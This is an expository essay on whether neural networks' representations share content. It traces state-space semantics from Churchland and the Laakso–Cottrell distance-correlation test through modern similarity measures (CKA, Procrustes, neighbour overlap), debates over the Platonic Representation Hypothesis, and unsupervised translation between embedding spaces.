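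The step from features in a continuous space to a countable network conflates being countable with having definite neighbours. Grindrod wants a network in which meaning depends on what lies nearest, so each feature needs definite neighbours. A set is countable if we can list its members one after another. The fractions between 0 and 1 are countable, but none has a nearest neighbour, because there is always another fraction between any two. So the features could be countable and still not form the kind of network Grindrod wants.

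The claim that most intermediate directions are meaningless is plausible for a direction between the features for salt and air conditioning, but it rests on intuitions about meaning. Finding out whether a model uses a direction requires experiments, such as steering with it. The result may also differ between regions of the space. A direction between the features for *warm* and *hot* might well stand for something, and Grindrod allows that words like "tall" may have continuous meanings.

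A sparse autoencoder always supplies a finite dictionary of latents, but the experimenter chooses its size, so a latent's neighbours depend partly on that choice. In a larger dictionary, a latent for salt may gain new neighbours for sea salt and table salt, even though the model has not changed. If nearness to other latents fixes content, the salt latent's content has then changed too.

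## Comparing networks by the distances between their states: the first tests and the objections

From the late 1980s, Churchland treated a neural network's concepts as positions in its activation space, so that the closer two activation patterns lie, the more similar their content. Fodor and Lepore, who called this view state-space semantics, objected that it gives no way to compare two networks whose spaces have different dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied with a method for comparing such networks and an experiment.

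### Churchland's two accounts of position

In Churchland's first account, every axis of the space had a meaning. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes an early example, a colour space whose axes stand for ranges of wavelengths. A pattern of activity stands for a colour because of its position on each axis.

Churchland also discussed Cottrell's face-recognition network. Its training set contained 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 of other scenes. After training, its hidden layer (the layer between input and output) represented faces and other scenes in separate regions of its activation space, and the face region was divided into a male part and a female part. Churchland took the average position in each part as a prototype, and positions midway between the two corresponded to faces of ambiguous gender. It is not obvious what property each axis of this space could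 stand for, because the images that would most strongly activate single hidden units showed aspects of whole faces rather than noses or chins.

Fodor and Lepore asked in 1992 when two people have the same state space. They argued that the spaces must at least have the same dimensions. But if each dimension stands for a property, we have to know whether your dimension and mine stand for the same one, and that is the old question about sameness of meaning. The difficulty is clear when networks differ in size, since nothing pairs the three axes of a three-unit hidden layer with the ten axes of a ten-unit one.

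By 1998 Churchland had changed the account. In a passage that Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, quotes, a point gets its content from its position relative to the other contentful points, together with its causal relations to features of the environment. The axes no longer matter. To compare two networks, Churchland suggested joining the prototypes in each with lines and checking whether the resulting solids have the same shape. If *AB* is the length of a line in one network and *A′B′* is the length of the corresponding line in the other, then

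$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|AB - A'B'|}{AB + A'B'}$$

This formula is sensitive to size as well as shape. If one solid is an exact copy of the other at twice the size, every line contributes 1/3 and the similarity is about 0.67. Churchland turned to Laakso and Cottrell for evidence from real networks, but their measure does not depend on size.

### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell agree with Churchland that a state's relations to other states determine its meaning. They deny that we can never find out whether two spaces contain the same relations. On their proposal, states of two networks represent the same thing just in case they stand in the same distance relations. The method has three steps:

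1. Give both networks the same *m* stimuli and record the hidden-layer activations that each stimulus produces.
2. Within each network, calculate the straight-line distance between every pair of these states. This gives a list of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances for each network.
3. Put the two lists in the same order, so that the distance between stimuli *i* and *j* in one network lines up with the distance between *i* and *j* in the other, and calculate the correlation between the lists.

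If *d* stands for the distances in the first network and *e* for those in the second, and a bar marks an average, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(e_{ij}-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(e_{ij}-\bar e)^2}}$$

It is 1 when the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relation. For example, suppose network X has two hidden units, network Y has three, and both receive a red, a purple and a green sample:

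| | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| State for red | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) |
| State for purple | (0.3, 0) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) |
| State for green | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.9) |
| Distance from red to purple | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance from purple to green | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Distance from red to green | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Every distance in Y is twice the corresponding distance in X, so the correlation is 1. We can calculate this without matching the axes of Y to those of X. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all of a network's states together does not change the distances, and differences in overall scale do not affect the correlation.

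The networks in the experiment learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Laakso and Cottrell started from measurements of the light from each sample and encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of four species:

- **Real:** twelve numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the intensity at one wavelength.
- **Binary:** the same twelve measurements, each written as eight binary digits, which makes 96 inputs.
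- **Gaussian:** the same twelve measurements, each spread as a bump over five input units.
- **Sequential:** the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, with one input unit per digit. The list was in order of colour, so these numbers carried some information about a sample's category but included no measurement of its light.

For each encoding they trained five networks, each with three hidden units and its own random starting weights. With 627 samples, each network yields 196,251 distances. A further experiment used only the real and sequential encodings, in slightly altered form, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. The networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these results:

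| Networks compared | Correlation of hidden-layer distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, three hidden units | above 0.87 |
| Different encodings (real, binary or Gaussian), three hidden units | above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, between three and ten hidden units | 0.934 on average, for both encodings |
| Real against sequential, in the experiment on size | about 0.3 |

Networks of different sizes agreed closely. Their hidden-layer distances correlated only weakly with the input distances (averaging 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one), so the agreement was not simply copied from the input. Ten extra networks with five hidden units each also agreed closely within each encoding (0.929 and 0.944).

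The agreement between encodings is less impressive, because three of the four encodings were already similar before training. The distances between samples in the real and Gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. Laakso and Cottrell had expected lower figures. Only the sequential encoding was nearly uncorrelated with the rest, and networks trained on it agreed least with the others. Their correlations with the other networks were somewhat lower than 0.8 in the first experiment and fell to about 0.3 in the second, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. Even so, the networks in the second experiment had learned to sort the same samples into the same five colours. Either their states differ considerably in meaning, or the correlation also depends on something besides meaning.

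Laakso and Cottrell published a longer study in 2000. Shea describes a variant of the test from that study which compares only the rank order of the distances, from the closest pair of samples to the most distant. Townsend recreated the study's experiments and obtained consistent results, but then found a limitation by training new networks to recognise faces. One set of photographs showed ten people and the other fifteen, with several pictures of each person. Townsend compared the networks' hidden layers twice, once using the distances between all the photographs and once using only the distances between prototypes, where a prototype is the average state for one person:

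| Networks | Ten people: all photographs | Ten people: prototypes | Fifteen people: all photographs | Fifteen people: prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hidden units | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 5 to 25 hidden units | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The smaller networks seem very similar by the original measure, but their arrangements of the people had almost nothing in common. Every network probably put pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart, which alone creates a strong correlation, even if Anna is next to Ben in one network and next to Carl in another. A high overall score therefore does not show that any particular category has kept its neighbours, which are what matter on Churchland's later account.

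### Neurons, properties and larger brains

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's experiment a decisive answer to the challenge from 1992. Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that they had wanted to know how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, whereas the experiment showed how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. They compare this to asking how vacuum tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers. The dimensions of a neural space are the activity levels of individual neurons, while those of a semantic space correspond to properties, and a position along one reflects what the thinker believes about the thing in question.

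The design of the experiment supports them. All the networks learned the same five categories from the same samples, so insofar as we can credit them with beliefs about colour, they had the same ones. The experiment did not include the case that worried Fodor and Lepore, in which one thinker has learned something that the other has not.

A space with few dimensions can sit inside one with more, as a flat sheet sits inside a room, and Churchland suggested comparing shapes within the part that the two spaces share. Fodor and Lepore object to this too. They imagine two people who put rocks in the same place on three dimensions (hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light), but one of them also has a dimension for animacy and thinks that rocks are much more animate than turtles. The two concepts match perfectly on the shared dimensions, yet Fodor and Lepore think it would be odd to say that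 the two people have the same concept of a rock.

Their example about brains is closer to the question of whether a feature survives scaling. Suppose a state of a group of neurons has the function of making an animal flee, and the neurons are then moved into a bigger brain with all their connections to one another preserved. It does not follow that any of their states still has the function of causing flight. The neurons may not even have a function of their own, since that depends partly on which other neurons they now connect to.

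The same could happen in a language model. A small model might have a French-text feature that makes it answer in French, and a larger model might contain a copy of all the small model's units, with the same connections among them. Some of the larger model's extra units might take input from the French-text feature and suppress French answers when the user has asked for English. If the extra units send nothing back to the copied ones, the copied units go through the same states as the originals on every text. The correlation between the two sets of distances is then 1, but the feature affects the output differently in the larger model.

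Developers do not usually make larger models in this way, and Laakso and Cottrell trained each of their networks separately, so the objection counts more against Churchland's picture of embedding than against their results. It does show that distances between states leave out what the states do. This omission was harmless in the colour networks, because every network was trained to turn on one output unit for red, another for yellow, and so on, but it matters for models that may use a feature differently. Comparing distances became a standard method in neuroscience after Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008) as a way to relate brain activity to computational models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that it can lead to incorrect inferences about mechanism there too.

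Shea defends the experiment against the complaint about dimensions. That complaint assumes that each hidden unit adds a semantic dimension, which Churchland no longer believed. In Shea's own theory, the vehicles of content are clusters of nearby states. A cluster represents a property that its samples share and that is relevant to the network's task. A layer with three units and a layer with ten can therefore both have a cluster for red.

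On this theory, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is sufficient but not necessary for sameness of content. Two networks could have clusters for the same five colours in different arrangements. Calvo Garzón raised this possibility as an objection to the test in 2003, but Shea takes it to show only that the arrangement of the clusters is not part of their content. If so, the states of the real and sequential networks could stand for exactly the same colours despite the correlation of 0.3 between the networks.

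But the claim of sufficiency also depends heavily on the networks' samples and outputs. Shea restricts it to networks that respond to the same samples with the same outputs, and argues that similar clusters in such networks have no basis for differing in content. This is a reasonable way to use the test, but it gives up Laakso and Cottrell's proposal that the distance relations alone settle what a state represents.

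### Which state is which

The third step of the method also requires information that the distances don't provide. To line up the two lists, a researcher has to know which state of network X goes with which state of network Y, and knows this because the same colour sample produced both. The method therefore assumes that the networks take the same kind of input. It cannot compare a network that takes text with one that takes images until someone has matched sentences to pictures.

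In return, the labels remove the circularity that troubles similarity-based holism, because the stimuli identify each state's neighbours, much as reference does in the two-factor strategy. Using labels also fits Churchland's later account, which includes causal relations to the environment. A holist who wants relations between states alone to determine content would have to do without them.

Four points are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a network's states for red, yellow, green and blue lie, in that order, at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The distances along the sides are 1, and the two diagonals, red to green and yellow to blue, are √2, or about 1.41. A second network has four states in the same arrangement, but we don't know which colours produced them. Of the 24 ways to pair the two networks' states, eight preserve every distance, because we can turn a square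 through four positions and also flip it over. One of the eight pairs red with yellow, yellow with green, green with blue and blue with red. The correlation between the two networks' distances is then 1, although every state is paired with the wrong colour.

The square also poses a problem within a single network. Each corner is at distance 1 from two of the others and √2 from the third. If a state's content consisted only in its pattern of distances to the other states, the states for red, yellow, green and blue would all have the same content.

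Real arrangements are rarely so symmetrical. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, tested whether irregular ones can be matched without labels. Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, takes two tables of distances, one for each person's concepts, and estimates which concepts correspond. For example, it might pair John's concept of a mushroom with Joan's, even though John thinks mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows they grow from spores.

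The algorithm gives every possible pair of concepts a score between 0 and 1, which starts near 0.5. It then raises or lowers each score repeatedly according to

$$N = \alpha E + \beta R - \chi I$$

*E* is any outside evidence that the two concepts match, such as a shared name. *I* is the strength of rival pairings that involve either concept. *R* is the support from relations inside the two systems. For concept *q* in system A and concept *x* in system B, it is

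$$R(q,x) = \frac{1}{\min(m,n)-1}\sum_{r\neq q}\sum_{y\neq x} e^{-|D(q,r)-D(x,y)|}\;C(r,y)$$

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of concepts in the two systems, *D* is the distance between two concepts in the same system, and *C*(*r*, *y*) is the current score for pairing *r* with *y*. The exponential is 1 if the two distances are equal and shrinks as they diverge. The pairing of mushroom with mushroom thus gains support if mushroom is about as far from fungus in both systems and the algorithm is already inclined to pair fungus with fungus. Setting α to 0 removes all outside evidence.

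Goldstone and Rogosky tested the algorithm on artificial systems. They scattered points at random over a plane, copied them, added a little noise to each copy's position and counted how often the algorithm paired every point with its own copy. With 0.3% noise and no outside evidence, it matched every point correctly less than half the time for systems of three points, 74% of the time for five and 92% for fifteen. Larger systems were easier because each point had more relations to set it apart. The algorithm could also distinguish two points that had the same set of distances to the rest, by using the distances among those other points. The square has no such differences, so at best the algorithm could settle on one of the eight matchings by chance.

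These results refute the claim that relations within two systems could never be enough to match their concepts, but they are weaker evidence about trained networks. At 0.6% noise, which would leave the two lists of distances almost perfectly correlated, the algorithm matched all fifteen points correctly only 17% of the time. That is still far better than guessing, which would succeed about once in 1.3 trillion attempts, but Laakso and Cottrell's networks differed much more, with correlations of around 0.9. In the simulations, a correct matching also existed because each point in the second system was a copy of a point in the first. Whether one exists between two people or two networks is part of what the holist and the atomist disagree about.

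With fifteen points and 0.6% noise, the algorithm matched 31% of the individual pairs correctly. Giving it one correct pair from outside evidence raised that figure far above 35.6%, the most it could have reached if this had fixed only that pair. The gain was larger because each known pair helps to determine others. In the square, for example, identifying the red state leaves only two of the eight matchings, which differ in whether yellow and blue are swapped. Identifying yellow as well determines which of the two is correct.

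Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that outside connections and internal relations work best together. They want to replace sameness of concept with correspondence, which is stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may be similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but they do not correspond, because John's concept of a crocodile is a better match for hers. They say that a correspondence does not show what either concept means. Even if we matched two networks' states perfectly, we would still not know whether any of those states stood for mushrooms.

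### Absolute and differential instability

Colour networks and scattered points do not show how much the relations change when a system learns something new. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, examine this for word meanings in language models. They distinguish absolute instability, which is change in the positions of the points in a model's space, from differential instability, which is change in the points' distances relative to one another. Rotating the whole space therefore produces only absolute instability. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication, because a word's meaning in such a model depends on which words are near it.

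Grindrod and colleagues also use this to answer the demand for shared semantic dimensions. In a simple model that counts which words occur together, each dimension is the number of times a word occurs near some other word. In models that use neural networks, the dimensions usually have no interpretation. Grindrod and colleagues therefore don't need to say which properties are basic enough to serve as dimensions. They can compare two models by listing each word's nearest neighbours, whatever the number of dimensions.

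They tried this on two pairs of models. The first model of the first pair counted the words within ten places of each word in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long. The second added Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", of just under 1,500 words. For the other pair they used word2vec, a small neural network that learns a vector for each word by predicting missing words from their context. They trained one model on about 143 million words of Wikipedia and another on the same articles plus the whole of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which added about 21 million words. Their lists for four words compare as follows:

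| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Nearest neighbours before | Nearest neighbours after | Listed neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | understand, it, see | understand, it, see | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| glass | 2 | 5 | chandeliers, prisms, brocade | saucer, waiter, table | 0 of 9 |
| can | very common | very common | could, must, will | could, must, will | 10 of 10, with the last two swapped |
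| atomism | 9 | 662 | hermeneutics, marxian, literalism | hermeneutics, literalism, dialectical | 7 of 10 |

Hemingway's story takes place in a café, so "glass" ended up near words for things found in one. "Know" hardly moved, and its cosine similarity to "understand" only rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284. Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it, and that a system becomes more stable as it grows. When a word's neighbours do change, as with "glass", they think the change reflects a real difference in use. On this view, changes do spread through the system as the instability argument predicts, but most are too slight to matter.

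The evidence from word2vec is weaker than the evidence from the novel. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same text give different vectors, and Grindrod and colleagues advise some caution about the results. With only one model for each body of text, we cannot tell how many of the changes around "atomism" came from the encyclopedia and how many from the random start. The neighbours that "atomism" kept are not very informative either. "Hermeneutics" is the nearest word in both models, but many philosophical terms could have a list of neighbours headed by "hermeneutics", "literalism" and "dialectical".

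There is also a difficulty in how Grindrod and colleagues apply the distinction. They treat the small change in the similarity of "know" and "understand" as mattering only if meaning is absolute position. But the similarity of two words is a relation between them, and rotating the space would not alter it, so the change is a small differential one. To say that "know" has kept its meaning, they have to ignore small changes in similarity and look only at the list of neighbours. This makes the function from relations to meanings many-to-one, as in Jackman's moderate holism, and they must choose how coarse to make it. For example, the ten words nearest to "can" are the same in both models, but "tend" and "allows" have changed places at the bottom of the list, so whether the meaning of "can" has changed depends on whether the order counts.

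## Modern similarity measures and the claim that models converge

Researchers still compare large networks roughly as Laakso and Cottrell did, by giving two networks the same inputs and checking how similarly the resulting states are arranged. They now have many measures of similarity, and two networks can be similar by one measure and different by another. Much of a recent dispute over whether large models are converging on a single representation has been about which measure to use.

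### Three measures and what each ignores

Suppose that *n* inputs go through two networks. The activation vectors from a layer of the first network form the rows of a matrix *X*, and those from a layer of the second form the rows of *Y*. After subtracting each column's average, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

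where ‖·‖ with the subscript *F* is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a simpler way to think of it. For each network, make a table of the dot products between the states for every pair of inputs. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, so it is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when the two layers are uncorrelated.

Procrustes distance measures how closely one set of states can be laid over the other. Both matrices are first scaled so that their squared entries add up to 1. Then

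$$d^2 = \min_Q \|X - YQ\|_F^2$$

where *Q* can be any rotation or reflection. If one layer has fewer units, adding columns of zeros makes the sizes equal. A distance of 0 means that the two sets have exactly the same shape.

Neighbour overlap uses only the identity of each input's nearest neighbours. If *N*(*i*) is the set of the *k* inputs closest to input *i* in the first network, and *M*(*i*) is the corresponding set in the second, the score is

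$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N(i)\cap M(i)|}{k}$$

CKA and Procrustes distance are unaffected by rotations, reflections and overall scaling, but they change when a representation is stretched along one direction. An older family of measures, based on canonical correlations, is unaffected by any invertible linear map, including such a stretch. Neighbour overlap is unaffected by rotation, scaling and any other change that leaves each input with the same *k* nearest neighbours.

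For example, suppose each of three networks has a layer with a single unit, and the inputs are three French sentences (*a*, *b*, *c*) and three German ones (*d*, *e*, *f*):

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network X | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Network Y | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Network Z | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 100 |

With one unit per layer, CKA is just the squared correlation between two rows. Taking *k* = 1, the measures give:

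| | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| X and Z | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1 |

X is much more similar to Y than to Z by CKA and Procrustes distance, but by neighbour overlap it matches Z perfectly and has nothing in common with Y. Which result is more useful depends on what later layers do with the unit. A later feature that is active whenever the unit exceeds 6 would separate French from German in all three networks. One that is active when the unit is between 2 and 5 would respond to sentence *c* in X and Z but to sentence *b* in Y. A later feature that multiplies the unit's value by a fixed weight would react to *f* almost eight times as strongly in Z as in X, a difference that doesn't affect neighbour overlap.

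The same goes for ignoring linear maps. If fine-tuning makes a French-text direction ten times as strong and cuts the weights that read it to a tenth, its role is unchanged, so a measure should ignore the stretch. But if those weights stay the same, the feature's effects grow tenfold. A measure calculated from one layer's activations cannot distinguish these cases, because its formula leaves out the weights that read the layer. If fine-tuning had changed only the links from the toy French-text feature to B and C, all of these measures would give the feature's layer a perfect score.

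### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper calls the endpoint of this convergence the platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things.

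Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by neighbour overlap (with *k* = 10) on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other image tasks agreed more closely with one another than weak models did. The more surprising comparison was between vision models and language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision model received the images and the language model received the captions, so the image-caption pairs determined which states were matched. They calculated the overlap for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models.

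The highest scores were about 0.16, so a caption and its image shared, on average, about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

They had first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They considered it too strict for their purpose, since it may not matter exactly how far apart a model puts an orange and Bill Gates. Their choice is reasonable, but it stipulates that only a state's relations to its near neighbours count, and holists and molecularists disagree about which relations count.

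Huh and colleagues also offered a mathematical reason to expect convergence. In an idealised world, events occur one after another, and each kind of input, such as pixels or words, records every event without losing information. Certain networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of two states in such a network approaches

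$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant, where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together. This quantity depends only on the events, so a network that receives images and a network that receives text end up with the same table of dot products. Real captions lose information, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not strictly cover them. An image also has no obvious way to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They predicted that agreement would be limited by how much information the two kinds of input share, and found that longer captions did raise the scores.

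### Tests and revisions in 2026

The most influential revision concerns chance. CKA between two completely unrelated layers is above 0, and it grows with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. Keeping the best of many layer pairs raises the score further, as buying more lottery tickets raises the chance of a win. Larger models are both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if they are no more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling one model's inputs, so that captions no longer matched their images, and repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layer pair. If τ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the calibrated score is

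$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 into 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. They found no such agreement on the distances between neighbours. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

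Whether two inputs count as "near" depends on how many inputs there are. In a set of 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a set of millions, the closest match in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the closest match in a language model is a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by adding candidates. With *k* = 10, overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. When they instead set *k* to 1% of the candidates, the score hardly changed. They conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that newer language models did not follow the original trend when ranked by performance on reasoning and knowledge tests.

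Two models that take the same kind of input agree far better. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models detailed captions of images from the same category and compared the rank order of the distances between the captions' representations, as in the later version of Laakso and Cottrell's test. Agreement between models from different families was 0.94 to 0.98. The collapse in overlap is evidence against convergence between images and text, but it is little evidence against the claim that two language models arrange texts alike.

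*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes another revision, which questions the contrast between local and global. It points out that neighbour overlap differs from CKA in two ways: it is local, and it ignores exact distances. To separate these properties, You, Jang and colleagues connected all the inputs in each model into a tree with the smallest possible total length and counted the connections that two models' trees shared. This measure covers the whole set but ignores distances, and the trend survived calibration. The trend weakened when shared connections also had to have similar lengths. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

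The best reply so far on behalf of the stronger hypothesis comes from Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*. It has three parts:

- **Calibration can remove a real trend.** The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and the layer with the highest chance level largely sets the threshold for the whole model. In one family of language models, calibrating the best layer pair turned a correlation with size of 0.68 into −0.85, though the family had only three sizes. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, the CKA trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested.
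- **The collapse in larger sets is partly a change of scale.** Ten neighbours among millions of inputs cover much shorter distances than ten among a thousand, so the two scores answer different questions.
- **The tree measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap.** About 88% of the connections that two models' trees shared joined an input to its single nearest neighbour. This weakens the case that the trees reveal global structure.

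Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains open. Huh and colleagues had cut off extreme activation values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues omitted that step, the trends for one family at middle depth reversed, to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the trend that survives calibration can depend on how researchers prepare the activations.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence that image and text models agree on coarse neighbourhoods, and that the more capable models in the original study agreed more. The evidence is against their agreeing on fine detail. It is unsettled whether overall geometry converges, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the shared representation would be.

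### Translating between text embeddings without paired inputs

All of these measures require knowing which state in one network corresponds to which state in the other. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to do without such pairings for text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors from one model's space into another's using a collection of vectors from each model, with the two collections drawn from different texts.

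For each model there is a small network that maps its vectors into a common space and another that maps them back out. Training pushes these networks to satisfy several conditions at once:

1. Translated vectors should be indistinguishable, as a group, from real vectors of the target model. A second set of networks tries to tell them apart, and the translator learns to defeat them.
2. Mapping a vector into the common space and back should return the original.
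3. So should translating it into the other model's space and back again.
4. The dot products between vectors should be the same before and after translation.

A translator that met only the first condition could send each text to the wrong place, as long as the overall cloud of points looked right. The other conditions make the translation preserve the structure within the cloud.

Each translator learned from a million passages per model, all from a collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. For the test, Jha and colleagues translated vectors for new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same passage. Some results for five text models were:

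| Translation | Accuracy with no translation | Accuracy with vec2vec | Accuracy on medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stella to GTE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Granite to GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.01 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because Stella, GTE and E5 are all built on an older language model called BERT, and their vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation. The other 14 of the 20 directions are the real test, and accuracy on them ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. This kind of training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues trained each translator several times and kept the best. They also report the average cosine similarity between translated and correct vectors, but this number can mislead. Their translator scored 0.83 from GTR to E5, and so did a rival method that matched almost no passages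 correctly.

This is much stronger evidence than Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations that relations within two systems can be enough to match them, because the models were trained separately and the second set of points was not copied from the first. The symmetry that prevents matching in a square of four colours is evidently not a serious obstacle with a million irregularly spaced points. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports a related result for people, in which rotations learned without paired data translated between spaces derived from different people's brain scans.

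However, the translation also depended on both collections coming from the same kind of text, which gave the two clouds similar shapes to begin with. A translator trained on Wikipedia answers often failed on medical records. A mapping that relations fix in one region of the space may therefore be wrong in another. The mapping also does not specify what any vector is about. Jha and colleagues worked out the topics of translated vectors by feeding topic names to the target model and seeing which ones landed nearby, so that information came from the target model's connection to text. The result is also compatible with atomism, since vectors that got their contents separately could still be arranged alike in both spaces.

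### Similar scores and different computations

A high similarity score doesn't show that two networks respond to the same property of their inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrated this for representational similarity analysis, with networks that scored as similar while relying on different properties of the images. Suppose someone adds a small dot to each photograph in a set of cats, dogs and lorries, with the dots for cats and dogs close together and the dot for lorries far from both. A network that uses only the shapes of things and a network that uses only the dots could then arrange the photographs in much the same way, because the distances between dots mirror the distances between shapes. Moving the dots would cause mistakes only in the network that uses them.

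Huh and colleagues have a partial answer. They restrict their claim to models that are good at many tasks, and argue that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, so a general model has less freedom to rely on a shortcut such as the dots. This makes the coincidence less likely in large models, but correlated properties are common in ordinary data too. French text, for instance, usually contains accented letters and French place names.

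This is the disjunction problem again, and Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that alignment scores cannot solve it, because two models may organise their inputs alike even if nothing settles which of several correlated properties their states stand for. They suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses a state. Williams (2025) similarly argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that matches between a model's states and the world are easy to find, and can ground content only if the model exploits them in a way that explains its success at a task. A defender of convergence can accept both arguments by claiming only that models learn the same statistical structure, and Landau and Keren allow that reading of the hypothesis. But convergence in this weaker sense does not establish what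 any feature stands for.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tried to show that agreement in representation can come apart from agreement in reasoning. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language models, with two larger models as a check, and found that:

- Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that most models got wrong and 0.830 on problems that most got right. In mathematics the order was reversed (0.76 and 0.89).
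- CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the answer would be right, and 0.274 in the layers after that point.
- A classifier trained on one model's activations predicted whether another model would be right 66% of the time. Removing the directions it relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a broader test.

The first result is the most robust, because neighbour overlap, which is much less sensitive to a layer's width, was also higher on the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). The result counts against the idea that models become alike because they get things right, at least outside mathematics. The classifier result is weak, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time.

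The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is harder to interpret. Usama and Chang take it to show that models encode problems alike and then reason differently. But elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.274. They also did not calibrate CKA, although they often compared only about 200 problems in layers with well over a thousand units. Models with random weights scored 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models. The high random-weight score could be due to chance, or it could arise because even a random network preserves some of the similarities among its inputs. Either way, a raw CKA of 0.87 is weak evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

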